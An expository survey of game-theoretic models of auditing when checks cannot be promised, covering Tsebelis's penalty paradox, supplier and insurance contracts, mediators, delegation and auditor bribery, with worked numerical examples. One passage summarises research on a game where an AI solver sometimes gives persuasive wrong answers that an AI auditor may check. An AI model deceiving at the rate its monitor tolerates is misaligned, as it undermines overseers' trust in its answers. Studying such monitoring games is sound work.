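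Tsebelis had little empirical support for his theory. He cited Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which judged the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime, and took this as indirect support. But penalties may deter crime even if the effect is hard to isolate. As Tsebelis noted, one reason for the difficulty is that legislatures tend to raise penalties when crime is rising. Laboratory experiments such as those in Rauhut's *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015) can test Tsebelis's prediction more directly.

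### Who receives the fine, and how costs rise

Higher fines reduce evasion in the tax compliance game, which seems to contradict Tsebelis. They do so because the IRS collects the fine, so a higher fine also raises the reward for an audit. If the emissions auditor kept a quarter of what a detected liar loses, raising F from 40 to 90 would raise the bonus from 10 to 22.5, and the lying rate would fall from 44 to 19 per cent.

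Graetz and colleagues also consider the burden of being audited, such as lost time, which falls on taxpayers and benefits nobody. This burden reduces the number of audits but leaves evasion unchanged, as Tsebelis would predict. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. The amount of lying therefore depends on how much of the penalty reaches the person who decides whether to check.

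The paradox also depends on the cost of effort. With the cost of 2.5e² used earlier, a fine that reduces the required detection rate from 20 to 10 per cent halves the cost of the last bit of effort, so a smaller share of false reports is enough to keep the auditor working. The lying rate drops from 44 to 21 per cent, and undetected lies fall from 7.1 to 3.8 per cent of all cases. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, found more generally that when both sides move at the same time, the paradox holds only if the available policies are discrete and the changes in payoffs are small enough. An auditor's thoroughness can vary continuously, so this objection seems to deserve more weight in auditing than in the speeding example.

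### Repeated play, first moves and many offenders

In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), two critics debated the model with its author. William Bianco objected that a single round is the wrong model because the two sides meet repeatedly. Repetition can replace commitment in some cases. For example, an authority that values honest reports may keep making its 160 checks every year because owners would start lying if it stopped.

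This works less well for a hired auditor who is paid only for findings. Such an auditor has no reason to fear widespread lying, because if all 200 owners over the limit lied, checking every clean report would cost 1,000 and earn 2,000. Owners also have to notice when checking becomes lax, and they can count visits more easily than they can judge how carefully the auditor read the records.

The order of moves matters too. Tsebelis claimed that his equilibrium survives when one side moves first. He argued that if the police enforced the law more often than the equilibrium rate, everyone would obey and the police would want to relax, but this assumes they are free to do so. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed that the paradox fails when the policy-maker moves first.

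For example, take an authority that can bind itself, does its own checking, and regards each undetected lie as a harm of 0.6. Preventing all the lies takes 160 checks, while doing nothing leaves a harm of 200 × 0.6 = 120, so it does nothing and every owner over the limit lies. If the fine F rises to 90, preventing the lies takes only 80 checks, so the authority commits to them and no one lies.

If the auditor can commit to a checking rate before owners report, rewards for findings can also work against the authority, because the auditor may gain from letting owners lie. Liability for missed lies can prevent this. Suppose the auditor's bonus of 10 consists of 7 in cash and 3 in avoided liability, because the auditor pays 3 for each undetected lie. Promising a rate just over 20 per cent keeps everyone honest and costs the auditor about 160. Promising just under 20 per cent leads all 200 owners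 to lie. The auditor then spends about 200 on checks, earns 280 for exposing 40 lies and pays 480 for missing the rest, a loss of 400. The auditor therefore loses less by keeping owners honest.

If the cash reward rises to 17, the auditor earns 680 and breaks even by letting everyone lie, but loses 160 by keeping everyone honest. The auditor therefore lets everyone lie, so a higher reward for catching liars increases lying. In the game without commitment, the same change would have reduced lying by more than half.

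Peter Ordeshook, the other critic in that exchange, argued that two-person games are not enough to model crime and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. The number of offenders matters most when the auditor has a limited budget. Graetz and colleagues noted that one taxpayer's chance of an audit then depends on how many others are lying.

Suppose the emissions auditor can make at most 190 checks. If owners lie at the usual 44 per cent, the auditor can make the 178 checks required, and the usual equilibrium holds. If everyone over the limit lies, however, there are 1,000 clean reports. The auditor would like to check them all but can check only 19 per cent, and at that rate lying is profitable. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the same industry with the same rules could settle into either. Here a larger fine has a clear benefit, because it can remove the worse equilibrium. With F at 90,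 deterrence requires checks on only 10 per cent of clean reports, which the auditor can manage even when everyone lies.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, thought that Tsebelis's critique of policy analysis had survived the comments on it. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same results in two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more strategies. The result is correct for the game he described, but it seems too fragile to use for setting fines without first asking who collects the money and what limits the checking.

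Different institutions often decide those questions, with a legislature usually setting the fines and a tax authority choosing its audits. Janet McCubbin, who reviewed both families of tax models at the US Treasury, concluded that the two institutions may need to coordinate closely. A legislature that raises a fine assuming that audits will stay the same may not get the effect it expects.

### Whether anyone reaches the equilibrium

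Tsebelis also argued that people need not be very rational to reach his equilibrium. After each period, they could compare the results of obeying and breaking the law, and switch to whichever had worked out better. But this kind of adjustment can overshoot the equilibrium. While checks are rare, lying rises above 44 per cent. Auditors then check more, owners lie less, and auditors cut back their checks again.

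Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, met this difficulty in a game between two AI models. One, the solver, answers questions and may give a persuasive but wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a closer examination. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, and pays for each audit and for false alarms. In the mixed equilibrium, the solver's probability of behaving well is

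(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

The solver's own punishment does not appear in this formula. It affects only how often the auditor intervenes, just as F does in the emissions example. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is not generally stable, so the models would not necessarily move towards it. They propose adjusting the rewards during training instead of fixing them in advance. Because training changes the models' behaviour only gradually, such adjustments can keep them close to behaving well without audits, even though that is not an equilibrium. People's behaviour could be unstable in the same way, so the rate of lying might cycle around 44 per cent instead of settling there.

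### Why the owners' lies are not a favour to the auditor

The lies that remain keep checking worthwhile, but no owner lies for that purpose. An owner over the limit expects 0 whether they lie or report honestly, and doesn't care about the auditor's income. The lying rate of 4/9 comes from the auditor's incentives. If owners lied less often, the auditor would stop checking and lying would become profitable. If they lied more often, the auditor would check everything and lying would leave them worse off than honesty.

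Some principals deliberately give an auditor a false report, called a *planted violation*, to see whether the auditor finds the fault. The principal knows the report is false, and it misleads nobody if the principal removes it in time. Each of the 71 undetected lies in the example, however, hides a real factory that is over its limit.

A principal can also write a contract expecting the audited party to lie sometimes. In *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1992), the principal chooses terms that give the audited party a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit, and accepts some noncompliance in exchange for efficiency. The audited party still lies for its own benefit, but the principal's choice of terms affects how often.

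## What can a contract still achieve when it cannot fix the checking?

A principal that does its own checking may be unable to promise how often it will check, but it can usually commit to prices, quantities and penalties. These terms determine how much the agent gains by lying and how much the principal gains by exposing a lie. Well-chosen terms make up for much of the principal's inability to commit to checking, although some of the best contracts are strange.

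### A supplier with hidden costs

In *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997), Khalil studies a buyer who orders goods from a supplier. Only the supplier knows how much the goods cost to make. The supplier might misreport low costs as high, because a buyer who believes the report will pay more.

Suppose a supplier's cost per part is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the buyer values q parts at 60√q. If the buyer knew the cost, it would order until the last part was worth only what it cost to make, which is 900 parts from a low-cost supplier and 225 from a high-cost one. If it paid exactly the supplier's cost, the buyer would earn 675 on average.

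When the buyer doesn't know the cost, a low-cost supplier can claim high costs, sell 225 parts at 2 each and make a profit of 225. Without audits, the buyer can get low-cost suppliers to report honestly only by paying them as much extra as they could gain by lying. Economists call this extra payment an *information rent*. The buyer can reduce the rent by ordering less from high-cost suppliers. The best contract without audits cuts their order to 100 parts, which lowers the rent to 100 and leaves the buyer with 600.

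Suppose an audit costs the buyer 45 and always reveals the true cost, and that a liar pays the buyer a penalty of 450. If the buyer audits half of all high-cost claims, the expected gain from a lie is 225 − 0.5 × 450 = 0, so the buyer no longer needs to pay any rent. But as in the emissions example, the buyer will audit only if some claims are false. An audit is worth its cost only if at least one high-cost claim in ten is a lie, since 0.1 × 450 = 45.

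Low-cost suppliers then lie one time in nine, according to the lying-rate formula from the emissions example with the penalty as the finding bonus. The buyer earns 650, or 50 more than without audits.

Khalil found that neither high-cost nor low-cost suppliers earn rent in such a contract, and that the buyer audits more often than it would if it could commit. In the example, a buyer who could commit would order 204 parts from high-cost suppliers and audit 45 per cent of their claims. Each additional part makes lying more tempting, so this buyer would order fewer parts to save on audits. Without commitment, the buyer doesn't have this reason to reduce the order, because penalties from liars cover the cost of the audits.

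Khalil also found that the buyer orders more from a high-cost supplier than it would if it knew the costs. This doesn't happen in the example, because the penalty is a fixed sum. It does happen if a supplier caught lying must return the overpayment and pay a fine of 225. A larger order then increases what an audit can recover, so the buyer will keep auditing even if suppliers lie less often. The buyer does best by raising the order from the efficient 225 parts to about 249, which reduces the lying rate from 11.1 to 10.5 per cent.

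### Why the buyer cannot just ask for the truth

The revelation principle fails here because the buyer can't commit to treating an admission as it would have treated the lie. Out of 1,000 suppliers, 500 have low costs, and about 56 of those falsely claim high costs. If the buyer persuaded those 56 to admit their low costs by offering them the same order of 225 parts and the same chance of an audit, every remaining high-cost claim would be true. The buyer would then stop auditing those claims, and all 500 low-cost suppliers would want to make one.

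Part of the revelation principle still holds when a contract cannot fix the checking. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that telling the truth can still be one of the audited party's best strategies, although the party may not always follow it. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, extended this result from one audited party to several when payments are possible, provided that at most one of them has private information.

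The underlying problem is that the principal learns too much from an honest report and cannot promise to ignore it. Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, therefore pass reports through a device that sometimes changes them. In their example, an employee reports which of two equally common types they are, and the employer then decides how fast the employee must work. With direct reports, the employer can earn at most 27.5, and one type tells the truth only half the time. With a device that mislabels that type about 20 per cent of the time, both types report truthfully to the device and the employer earns 28.7.

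Without the device, an employee who sometimes lies must be exactly indifferent between the two reports. The device gives the employer more freedom in setting wages, because employees only have to prefer the gamble that follows from telling the truth to the one that follows from lying.

### A mediator between buyer and supplier

In *Mediated Audits*, Pollrich (2015) applies this idea to audits. The supplier reports its costs in confidence to a mediator, who chooses the order and price and later advises the buyer whether to audit. The buyer can ignore this advice, so following it must be in the buyer's interest.

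Khalil's contract is wasteful because some low-cost suppliers lie and escape an audit. In the example, about 28 of the 1,000 suppliers do this, and each makes 225 parts when it should make 900. The mediator can give them the large order instead. A low-cost supplier who reports truthfully then gets the large order 17 times out of 18. Otherwise, it gets the small order and the mediator advises an audit. A supplier who claims high costs always gets the small order, and the mediator advises an audit half the time.

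A buyer who receives this advice knows that the supplier has made 225 parts, but not what the supplier told the mediator. One in ten of these suppliers has low costs, so an audit is just worth its cost. The buyer earns 656 instead of 650, or about 657 if the mediator also adjusts the orders.

Under this arrangement, low-cost suppliers who tell the truth still pay the penalty if the buyer audits them. Pollrich grants that this perverts the usual idea of punishing people for false reports. Lying is still unattractive to these suppliers, because they would be audited half the time instead of one time in 18. The price of the large order includes a small premium to make up for the risk.

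Pollrich proves that, with two types of supplier, the best contract never needs more than three combinations of order and price. He also finds that audits are not worthwhile when penalties are below a threshold. In the example, the threshold is 180, but it would be 45 if the buyer could commit.

Pollrich suggests that consultants could act as the mediator by negotiating the contract and then recommending whether to audit. They would have to keep the supplier's report secret from the client who pays them. In the example, the buyer's profit would rise by only about 1 per cent. The result may matter more for theory. Pollrich points out that earlier arguments for outside auditors compared them with principals who used only simple contracts, so those arguments may overstate what an outsider adds.

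### Charging honest suppliers

In the preliminary note *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, Pollrich (2015) removes the need for lies by making an audit cover its own cost even when the report is true.

Suppose an audited supplier who truthfully claimed high costs must pay the buyer 45, exactly what the audit cost. The buyer then loses nothing by auditing a true claim, so it remains willing to audit even if every supplier is honest. High-cost suppliers would refuse a contract that lost them money, so the buyer adds the expected charge to the price in advance.

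For example, suppose the penalty for lying is 120, which is too small for a mediator to help. The buyer orders 100 parts from high-cost suppliers, pays 245 for them and audits every high-cost claim. An honest high-cost supplier ends up with 245 − 200 − 45 = 0. A low-cost supplier who lies gets 245 − 100 − 120 = 25, so the buyer has to leave honest low-cost suppliers a rent of only 25 instead of 100. The buyer earns 615, compared with 600 without audits.

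In general, let φ be the share of suppliers with low costs, P the penalty and c the cost of an audit. Auditing every high-cost claim in this way saves P − c on each low-cost supplier and costs c on each high-cost one. The average gain is

φ(P − c) − (1 − φ)c = φP − c,

which is positive whenever P > c/φ. In the example, this means any penalty above 90. For penalties between 90 and 180, the buyer gains from audits only if it can also impose a smaller charge. The maximum punishment principle therefore fails here.

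Inaccurate audits can have the same effect. Suppose an audit always recognises a low-cost supplier but mistakes an honest high-cost supplier for a liar with probability c/P. With a penalty of 120, that probability is 37.5 per cent, so the buyer expects to collect 45 from auditing an honest supplier, which again covers the cost of the audit. If the buyer could commit to auditing, such errors would only harm it, because it has to compensate suppliers for them.

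The charge for telling the truth works more like an audit fee than a punishment, because honest suppliers get it back through the price. Pollrich assumes that the price can't depend on whether the buyer audits, and notes in *Mediated Audits* that if it could, there would be no commitment problem with perfect audits. The charge nearly removes that restriction, which explains why it works so well. The table compares the arrangements when the penalty for lying is 450.

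| Arrangement | Parts ordered at high cost | High-cost claims audited | Low-cost suppliers who lie | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the costs | 225 | none | none | 675 |
| Buyer can promise audits | 204 | 45% | none | 664 |
| Charge for honest suppliers | 202 | 50% | none | 663 |
| Mediator, same orders as Khalil's contract | 225 | 50% | none | 656 |
| Khalil's contract, fixed penalty | 225 | 50% | 11% | 650 |
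| No audits | 100 | none | none | 600 |

The charge leaves the buyer only just willing to audit, so it might not audit at the intended rate. Strausz's *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization* shows that the parties can reduce this kind of problem by tying the contract to a random signal that they learn midway. For example, a public draw could select half the high-cost claims and attach a charge of slightly more than 45 only to those claims. The buyer would then gain by auditing exactly those suppliers.

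A more serious weakness is that someone has to establish that a real audit took place. A buyer who could collect 45 just by signing a form that confirms the supplier's claim would take the charge and avoid the cost of checking. An audit fee can therefore give the buyer a reason to audit, but not a reason to audit carefully.

### Which promise is worth more?

A regulator might be able to promise what standards it will impose but not how often it will inspect, or promise how often it will inspect but not what standards it will impose. Ahmadzadeh compares these two cases for a regulator that cannot impose fines. Each firm privately knows the strictest emission standard under which it would stay open, and would prefer a laxer one. If the regulator sets a standard stricter than that limit, the firm shuts down or leaves, and both sides get nothing.

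If the regulator could fully commit, it would inspect some firms at random and reward the truthful ones with a laxer standard than they need. Firms would find this reward hard to believe, because the regulator would have to grant it just after learning that the firm could meet a stricter standard.

A regulator that can commit only to standards can still make its inspections believable. Suppose the strictest limits that firms can bear range from 20 to 100 tonnes. The regulator offers 40 tonnes to any firm that doesn't ask for an inspection. A firm that needs 60 tonnes asks for one and gets 60 once the inspector confirms the need. The regulator also commits to a 20-tonne limit for any firm that asks for an inspection and doesn't get one. That limit would make the firm shut down, and the regulator would rather inspect than lose all the benefit of keeping the firm open.

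Ahmadzadeh proves that this regulator does as well as one that can commit fully but must inspect each firm either for certain or not at all. It loses only the gain from combining random inspections with rewards. Khalil's buyer can't use the same approach, because the buyer decides whether to audit after the supplier has produced the goods.

A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better than this, and sometimes worse. It has to choose the limit for uninspected firms afterwards, and those firms include dirty ones that it meant to shut out. If a slightly laxer limit would let many of these dirty firms stay open, the regulator would be tempted to relax it. To avoid that temptation, it has to inspect some firms that are not worth the cost of an inspection.

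If every firm is worth inspecting, the two kinds of commitment work equally well, and a simple promise to inspect any firm that asks is enough. Even without commitment, some firms can ask for inspections while others accept a common limit, at least in the relatively simple equilibria that Ahmadzadeh examines.

He offers an example of each kind of regulator. The United States Environmental Protection Agency enforces standards written into federal law, but its inspections depend on budgets that Congress sets every year. The European Union's emissions trading system required accredited verifiers from its pilot phase in 2005–2007, but governments gave in to industry pressure and handed out too many free allowances, and the carbon price fell to almost zero. According to his results, the American agency can make the more useful promise. But to get the full benefit of that promise, the agency would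 need a fallback standard harsh enough to close factories whenever it missed an inspection, and legislators may be unwilling to write such a standard into law.

### Insurance claims and company loans

An insurer that exposes an exaggerated claim saves the difference between the payment for the claimed loss and the payment for the true one. It can therefore give itself more reason to audit by widening that difference. Boyer (2001), in *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, studies policyholders who have had a real accident but may overstate the damage. He cites an Insurance Research Council estimate that such overstatement accounts for 90 per cent of excessive insurance payments.

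Suppose losses are either 1,000 or 3,000, equally often, and an audit costs 200. If the insurer pays each loss exactly, exposing a lie saves it 2,000, and policyholders with a small loss lie about 11 per cent of the time. If it pays 900 for the small loss and 3,100 for the large one, exposing a lie saves it 2,200, and the lying rate falls to 10 per cent. The wider gap between the payments also makes lying more tempting, but the insurer responds by auditing more often.

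In Boyer's best contract, the insurer pays a flat sum for small losses, which is too little on average, and overpays large ones. The overpayment shrinks as the loss grows. The insurer doesn't collect the fine for fraud, so a larger fine leads to fewer audits but doesn't change these payments. Boyer derives these results for one plausible kind of equilibrium and acknowledges that there may be others.

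The available evidence doesn't support the predicted overpayment. Boyer reports that Keith Crocker and Sharon Tennyson found that insurers typically underpay large losses, and that the underpayment grows with the loss. This fits his prediction that payments rise more slowly than losses, but not his prediction that insurers overpay large losses. Boyer replies that insurers also have to cover marketing and other expenses, which could reduce all payments enough to hide the effect. If so, it would be hard to tell from payments alone whether insurers overpay large losses to strengthen their reason to audit.

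In *Liars Never Prosper*, Persons (1997) considers contracts between a company and investors who monitor its managers only when they expect to benefit. Efficient contracts sometimes lead managers to make false reports, which can benefit everyone involved by reducing monitoring costs. One possible reason is that investors who gain from monitoring even when a bad report is true will monitor every bad report, while investors whose gain comes from catching occasional lies may be willing to monitor only some. Persons finds that optimal contracts always lead to some misreporting when renegotiation costs are low.

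Persons finds that when the optimal contract has two investors, it is efficient for one to lose when the other decides to monitor. Presumably the investor who monitors gains partly at the other's expense, and so has a reason to monitor that doesn't depend on finding a lie.

### Checking during the work or afterwards

The timing of a check also affects how willing the principal is to make it. In Strausz's model, an employer can either watch an employee at work, which he calls *monitoring*, or wait for the result and then decide whether to investigate, which he calls *auditing*. The two methods cost the same and are equally accurate. An employee who works always succeeds, and one who shirks succeeds only some of the time.

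If the employer can commit to a checking policy, waiting for the result before checking can never hurt, because the employer could promise to ignore the result. Without commitment, a good result makes the employer less suspicious and therefore less willing to check. Suppose the employee works 80 per cent of the time and always succeeds when working, a shirker succeeds half the time, and a check costs 1. Before the result is known, a check has a 20 per cent chance of catching a shirker, so the employer is willing to check if doing so would save a wage of at least 5. After a success, that chance falls to 11 per cent, and the wage has to be at least 9.

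On the other hand, a failure in this model proves that the employee shirked, so the employer will certainly investigate it. If working costs the employee 2, a wage of 4 is then enough to make working worthwhile, because a shirker would keep the wage only half the time. Every employee works, no project fails and the employer never has to investigate. Full honesty can last because the employer threatens to investigate only failures, and a failure gives the employer a reason to follow through. As Strausz notes, this no longer holds if employees who work also fail occasionally.

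Auditing only failures can be expensive when shirkers rarely fail. If they succeed 90 per cent of the time, the wage has to rise to 20, which leaves the employee 18 after the cost of working. Strausz finds that monitoring, where the employer decides on checks before seeing the results, is better when the employer can't promise such a large wage, and can also be better when the wage would leave too much to the employee.

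### Inaccurate audits, lost fines and repeated dealings

Ahmadzadeh's contracts rely heavily on accurate inspections. A clean firm gains nothing by asking for an inspection if the inspector always discovers how clean it is. He contrasts this with a 1989 model by Jeffrey Banks, in which an agency requests a budget and inspections sometimes reveal nothing. Low-cost agencies then benefit from posing as high-cost ones, so the requests carry no information. Pollrich reports that a mediator still helps when audits are imperfect, so mediated audits depend less on accuracy.

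The buyer in the supplier example audits only because it collects the penalty. If the penalty of 450 went to the treasury, an audit would cost the buyer 45 and bring in nothing, and the buyer would go back to earning 600. Boyer's insurer and Strausz's employer gain by avoiding a payment, so they would still have a reason to check even if the state kept every fine. Pollrich notes that if liars had to repay the whole price as well as the penalty, the punishment would have no limit and the buyer could get as close as it liked to the full-information result, with or without commitment.

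Boyer's policyholders make only one claim, so they never gain by understating a loss. But when premiums depend on past claims, some people have a reason to hide small losses. A low-cost supplier also has more to lose by being honest when it deals with the same buyer repeatedly, because a buyer who learns of its low costs this year can offer a lower price next year. On the other hand, a reputation for auditing may reduce the buyer's need for any of these contracts.

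## Does hiring an outside auditor solve the problem?

A principal cannot strengthen its own incentive to check by paying itself a bonus, but it can offer one to an outside auditor. If exposing a false emissions report is worth 10 to the authority, the authority has only that much reason to check, even if it would like owners to believe it has more. It can promise an auditor more than 10 for exposing the same report.

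Suppose the authority hires an outside auditor and publicly promises a finding bonus of 100. By the lying-rate formula, owners over the limit then lie about 4 per cent of the time instead of 44. Out of 1,000 factories, 8 file false reports, the auditor makes 162 checks, and about 6 lies go undetected, compared with 71 when the bonus was 10. The authority also pays less, about 162 instead of 178, because bonuses still only cover the cost of the checks on average. This is close to the 160 it would spend if it could commit itself.

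### Delegation in place of commitment

Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that delegation can solve a similar problem in income tax. In their model, the government can make binding promises only about the totals in its audit policy, because outsiders cannot see how it divides the audit budget. The government can still do as well as it would with full commitment if it hands the audits to a manager whose pay depends on those totals. It does worse if it commits to the same totals but runs the audits itself.

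For example, suppose everyone can see that a ministry paid for 160 checks, but not which factories the inspectors visited. Once the reports are in, a ministry that chooses the factories itself may want to spare those in struggling regions, and owners there will learn to lie. The government cannot choose in advance what it will want at that point, but it can give the decision to the head of a separate agency whose pay depends only on the totals, and who therefore gains nothing by sparing those factories.

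Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compared an employer who monitors a worker with one who pays an equally capable supervisor to do it. Only the person who monitors sees the result, and nobody can commit to monitoring. Strausz found that the employer does better by hiring the supervisor, for two reasons.

One advantage of hiring an outside auditor is that the employer can set separate incentives for the auditor and the person being audited. In the supplier example, the penalty of 450 was both the supplier's loss and the buyer's reward for an audit, so the buyer could not change one without changing the other. A buyer who hires an auditor can choose a penalty for the supplier and a different reward for the auditor.

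Hiring a supervisor also lets the employer make wage promises that nobody would otherwise believe. If a worker is due 50 after a good result and nothing after a bad one, an employer who alone sees the result can save 50 by reporting a good result as bad. A supervisor who doesn't keep the 50 doesn't have that reason to lie.

Delegation is harder when there are many auditors. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, point out that Melumad and Mookherjee's scheme relies on a single auditor whose work affects the totals, whereas one inspector among thousands barely affects them. Suppose a tax authority wants its inspectors to audit only reports below a cutoff, where they will find nothing because cheats report exactly the cutoff. Inspectors will audit above the cutoff instead if they are paid for the evasion they uncover,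 and will shirk if they are not.

Di Porto and colleagues applied their model to audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. The data were consistent with inspectors trying to catch as many cheats as possible. If INPS could impose the cutoff policy centrally, it would collect only about 5 per cent more, partly because it already collects over 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum. These estimates depend heavily on the model, since the data cover only firms that inspectors chose to audit.

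Paying for findings has another limit when closer monitoring deters offences. Suppose an inspector can catch 10 per cent of 300 offences, or watch more closely, deter most of them and catch 50 per cent of the remaining 60. Both options produce 30 findings and the same pay, so the inspector chooses the one that takes less effort. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that, for this reason, an authority that pays for detected offences often cannot get a high level of monitoring, even with unlimited funds. The emissions auditor's bonus of 100 avoids this problem because the auditor decides whether to check after the reports have arrived, when it is too late to deter anyone.

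### If the contract can change in secret

These arguments assume that the audited party knows the auditor's contract, that nobody can change it in secret, and that the auditor can prove a finding. None of this is certain in practice.

With a bonus of 100, once the reports are in, the authority expects to pay 162 in bonuses for exposing about 1.6 lies, which is worth only 16 to it. The auditor expects only to break even, so both are better off if the authority pays the auditor 20 to cancel the contract. Owners who suspect such a deal will go back to lying as often as they would if the authority did the checking itself. A bonus written into a published law should be safer than one in a private contract, because the authority can't quietly cancel it.

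*Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship* describes a similar problem with contracts that prevent a supervisor from colluding with an agent. The best such contract is wasteful after the event, so the parties have a reason to renegotiate it. If they can, in some cases the best contract necessarily leads to collusion.

### When the auditor cannot prove a finding

If the auditor's evidence is soft, the bonus of 100 is useless because the auditor can call any clean report false and collect it without checking. If the authority pays the same amount whatever the auditor says, the auditor has no reason to lie, but also no reason to check.

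Iossa and Legros (2004), in *Auditing and Property Rights*, prove that money alone cannot solve this problem if the principal relies only on the auditor's report, because the auditor would give whichever answer pays best. They solve it by giving the auditor an option to buy the audited asset.

Suppose a company has the right to use a public forest, which will be worth either 100 or 40 to its next user, with equal probability. Better care makes the higher value more likely. The government offers an auditor the right to take over the forest for 80. An auditor who buys without checking pays 80 for an expected value of 70, an expected loss of 10. An auditor who checks can buy only when the forest is worth 100, and gains 20. The auditor therefore has a reason to check before buying, and the government can infer from a purchase that the forest is in good condition.

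The company receives the 80 when the auditor buys the forest. Otherwise, it keeps the forest and pays the government 40 for it, which leaves it with nothing if the forest is in poor condition. Without an audit, the company would gain 60 by leaving the forest in good condition, since it would pay 40 for something worth 100. If the auditor discovers that the forest is in good condition, the company loses the forest but receives 80, which is more than the 60 it would have gained by keeping it.

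There is a limit to how much checking the option can buy. The price has to be at least the forest's expected value, or the auditor would buy blindly. If v is the probability of the high value and Δ the difference between the two values, knowing the truth is worth at most

v(1 − v)Δ

to the auditor. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 15. If 95 per cent of forests were in good condition, it would be only 2.85, so the option gives little protection against rare problems.

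Iossa and Legros found that the government may do better not to ask the company about the forest's condition, even though the company knows it. If the company revealed the truth before the auditor paid, the auditor could say "good" without checking and without risking overpaying. The government would then have to pay auditors to admit they had learned nothing.

The results depend on the assumptions that the government has a limited budget, that nobody can certify the audit's outcome, and that both the company and the auditor are free to walk away. Iossa and Legros say Argentina used a similar arrangement for electricity networks. Concessions ran for 95 years, with bidding every ten, and an outside bidder who won had to pay the bid to the current owner.

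Hiring an outside auditor leaves open the possibility that the company and the auditor collude, as they could in the forest example. If the forest is worth only 40, an auditor who buys it for 80 loses 40, but the company receives 80 instead of nothing. The company could secretly pay the auditor 60, leaving each of them 20 better off at the government's expense.

### Auditors who take bribes

Suppose the emissions auditor has proof that a report is false. The owner would pay up to 50 to keep the proof hidden, since that would keep the gain of 10 and avoid the loss of 40. If the auditor's bonus is 10, any bribe between 10 and 50 leaves both better off.

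Higher fines make this worse. If the loss from detection rises from 40 to 90, the largest bribe worth paying rises from 50 to 100. For this reason, Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that the harshest possible punishment is not the best when auditors can collude. In their model, shareholders use an auditor's report in a manager's contract, and the auditor is useful only if he has good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

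The authority could prevent bribes with a bonus above 50. In the emissions example, the bonus costs nothing extra on average because it also makes lies rarer. But it can be expensive if auditors would have checked without it. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and so has to reward both for refusing bribes. It finds that the principal has to weigh the cost of these rewards against the deterrence lost by letting dishonest auditors take bribes.

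Tolerating bribes can reduce lying, because a bribe also punishes the owner and rewards the auditor for checking. Suppose the owner and auditor agree on a bribe of 30. A liar who is caught now loses 20 overall, and the auditor gains 30 from each lie found. In the new equilibrium, the auditor checks a third of the clean reports, and owners over the limit lie about 14 per cent of the time. The number of lies falls from 89 to 28, although the authority never hears about any of them. *Frequent Audits and Honest Audits* (2022) likewise finds that tolerating collusion can encourage firms to invest in compliance.

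The result depends on the size of the bribe. If the bonus is only 4 and owners can buy silence for 6, a liar is still 4 better off after being caught. All 200 owners over the limit lie, and the auditor checks every clean report, finds every lie and reports none. Raising the fine to 90 changes nothing if the bribe stays at 6, because nobody pays the fine. This is one way an easily compromised auditor can be as useless as Khalil and Lawarree found. In their model, the deterrent to collusion is the risk of later detection, and they use the model to justify audit reforms that focus on penalties for chief executives.

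Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 paper suggests combining internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may involve sending in the external auditors at random. This result depends on finding external auditors who are incorruptible.

Strausz finds that a separate monitor is still worth hiring when collusion is possible, although the risk of collusion limits the wages that the employer can promise. In *Private monitoring, collusion and the timing of information*, a third party can make the principal's private findings credible by certifying them, but this may not be worthwhile if the third party might collude with the agent.

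### The hope of being hired again

Even without a bribe, an auditor may hide a finding to keep a client. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, quotes a 1978 complaint that owning a single share disqualifies an auditor, while the profession ignores the much greater threat of losing a client who dislikes the auditor's opinion.

Acemoglu's model has a manager who wants every project to continue, shareholders who want to stop the bad ones, and an auditor who sometimes discovers that the manager's report is too optimistic. If the manager and auditor could make enforceable side deals, the shareholders should base the auditor's fee on the auditor's report. In practice, auditors usually get a flat fee and face lawsuits if they fail. Acemoglu explains this by assuming that side deals are impossible, but that auditors want to be rehired because they earn more from a client than they could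 elsewhere.

A bonus would make the client even more valuable to the auditor, which would give the auditor more reason to keep the manager happy. The threat of a lawsuit does not have this drawback, so Acemoglu concludes that a flat fee combined with legal punishment works better than a bonus under these conditions.

A manager can use the threat of dismissal to make an auditor collude only if the threat is believable and shareholders would not take a dismissal as proof of bad news. Giving auditors extra work makes collusion easier, because it creates other possible reasons for firing them. Collusion is also more likely when auditors compete less. Whether an auditor colludes can also depend on what other auditors do, presumably because replacing a strict auditor helps the manager only if the next one is more lenient.

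*Restricted competition as a reward for public service* (1989) seems to recommend the opposite. In its model, the government limits competition so that auditors earn high profits, then threatens to revoke the licence of any auditor who helps taxpayers cheat. This keeps taxpayers honest with few audits. The two results are compatible because high profits make auditors careful when the government can take those profits away, but lenient when the client can.

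### What each kind of fee rewards

All of these payments affect the finding bonus b, which can be written as

b = w + dL − R,

where w is the cash reward for a finding, d is the chance that a missed misreport later comes to light, L is what the auditor then has to pay, and R is the income the auditor loses by exposing the client.

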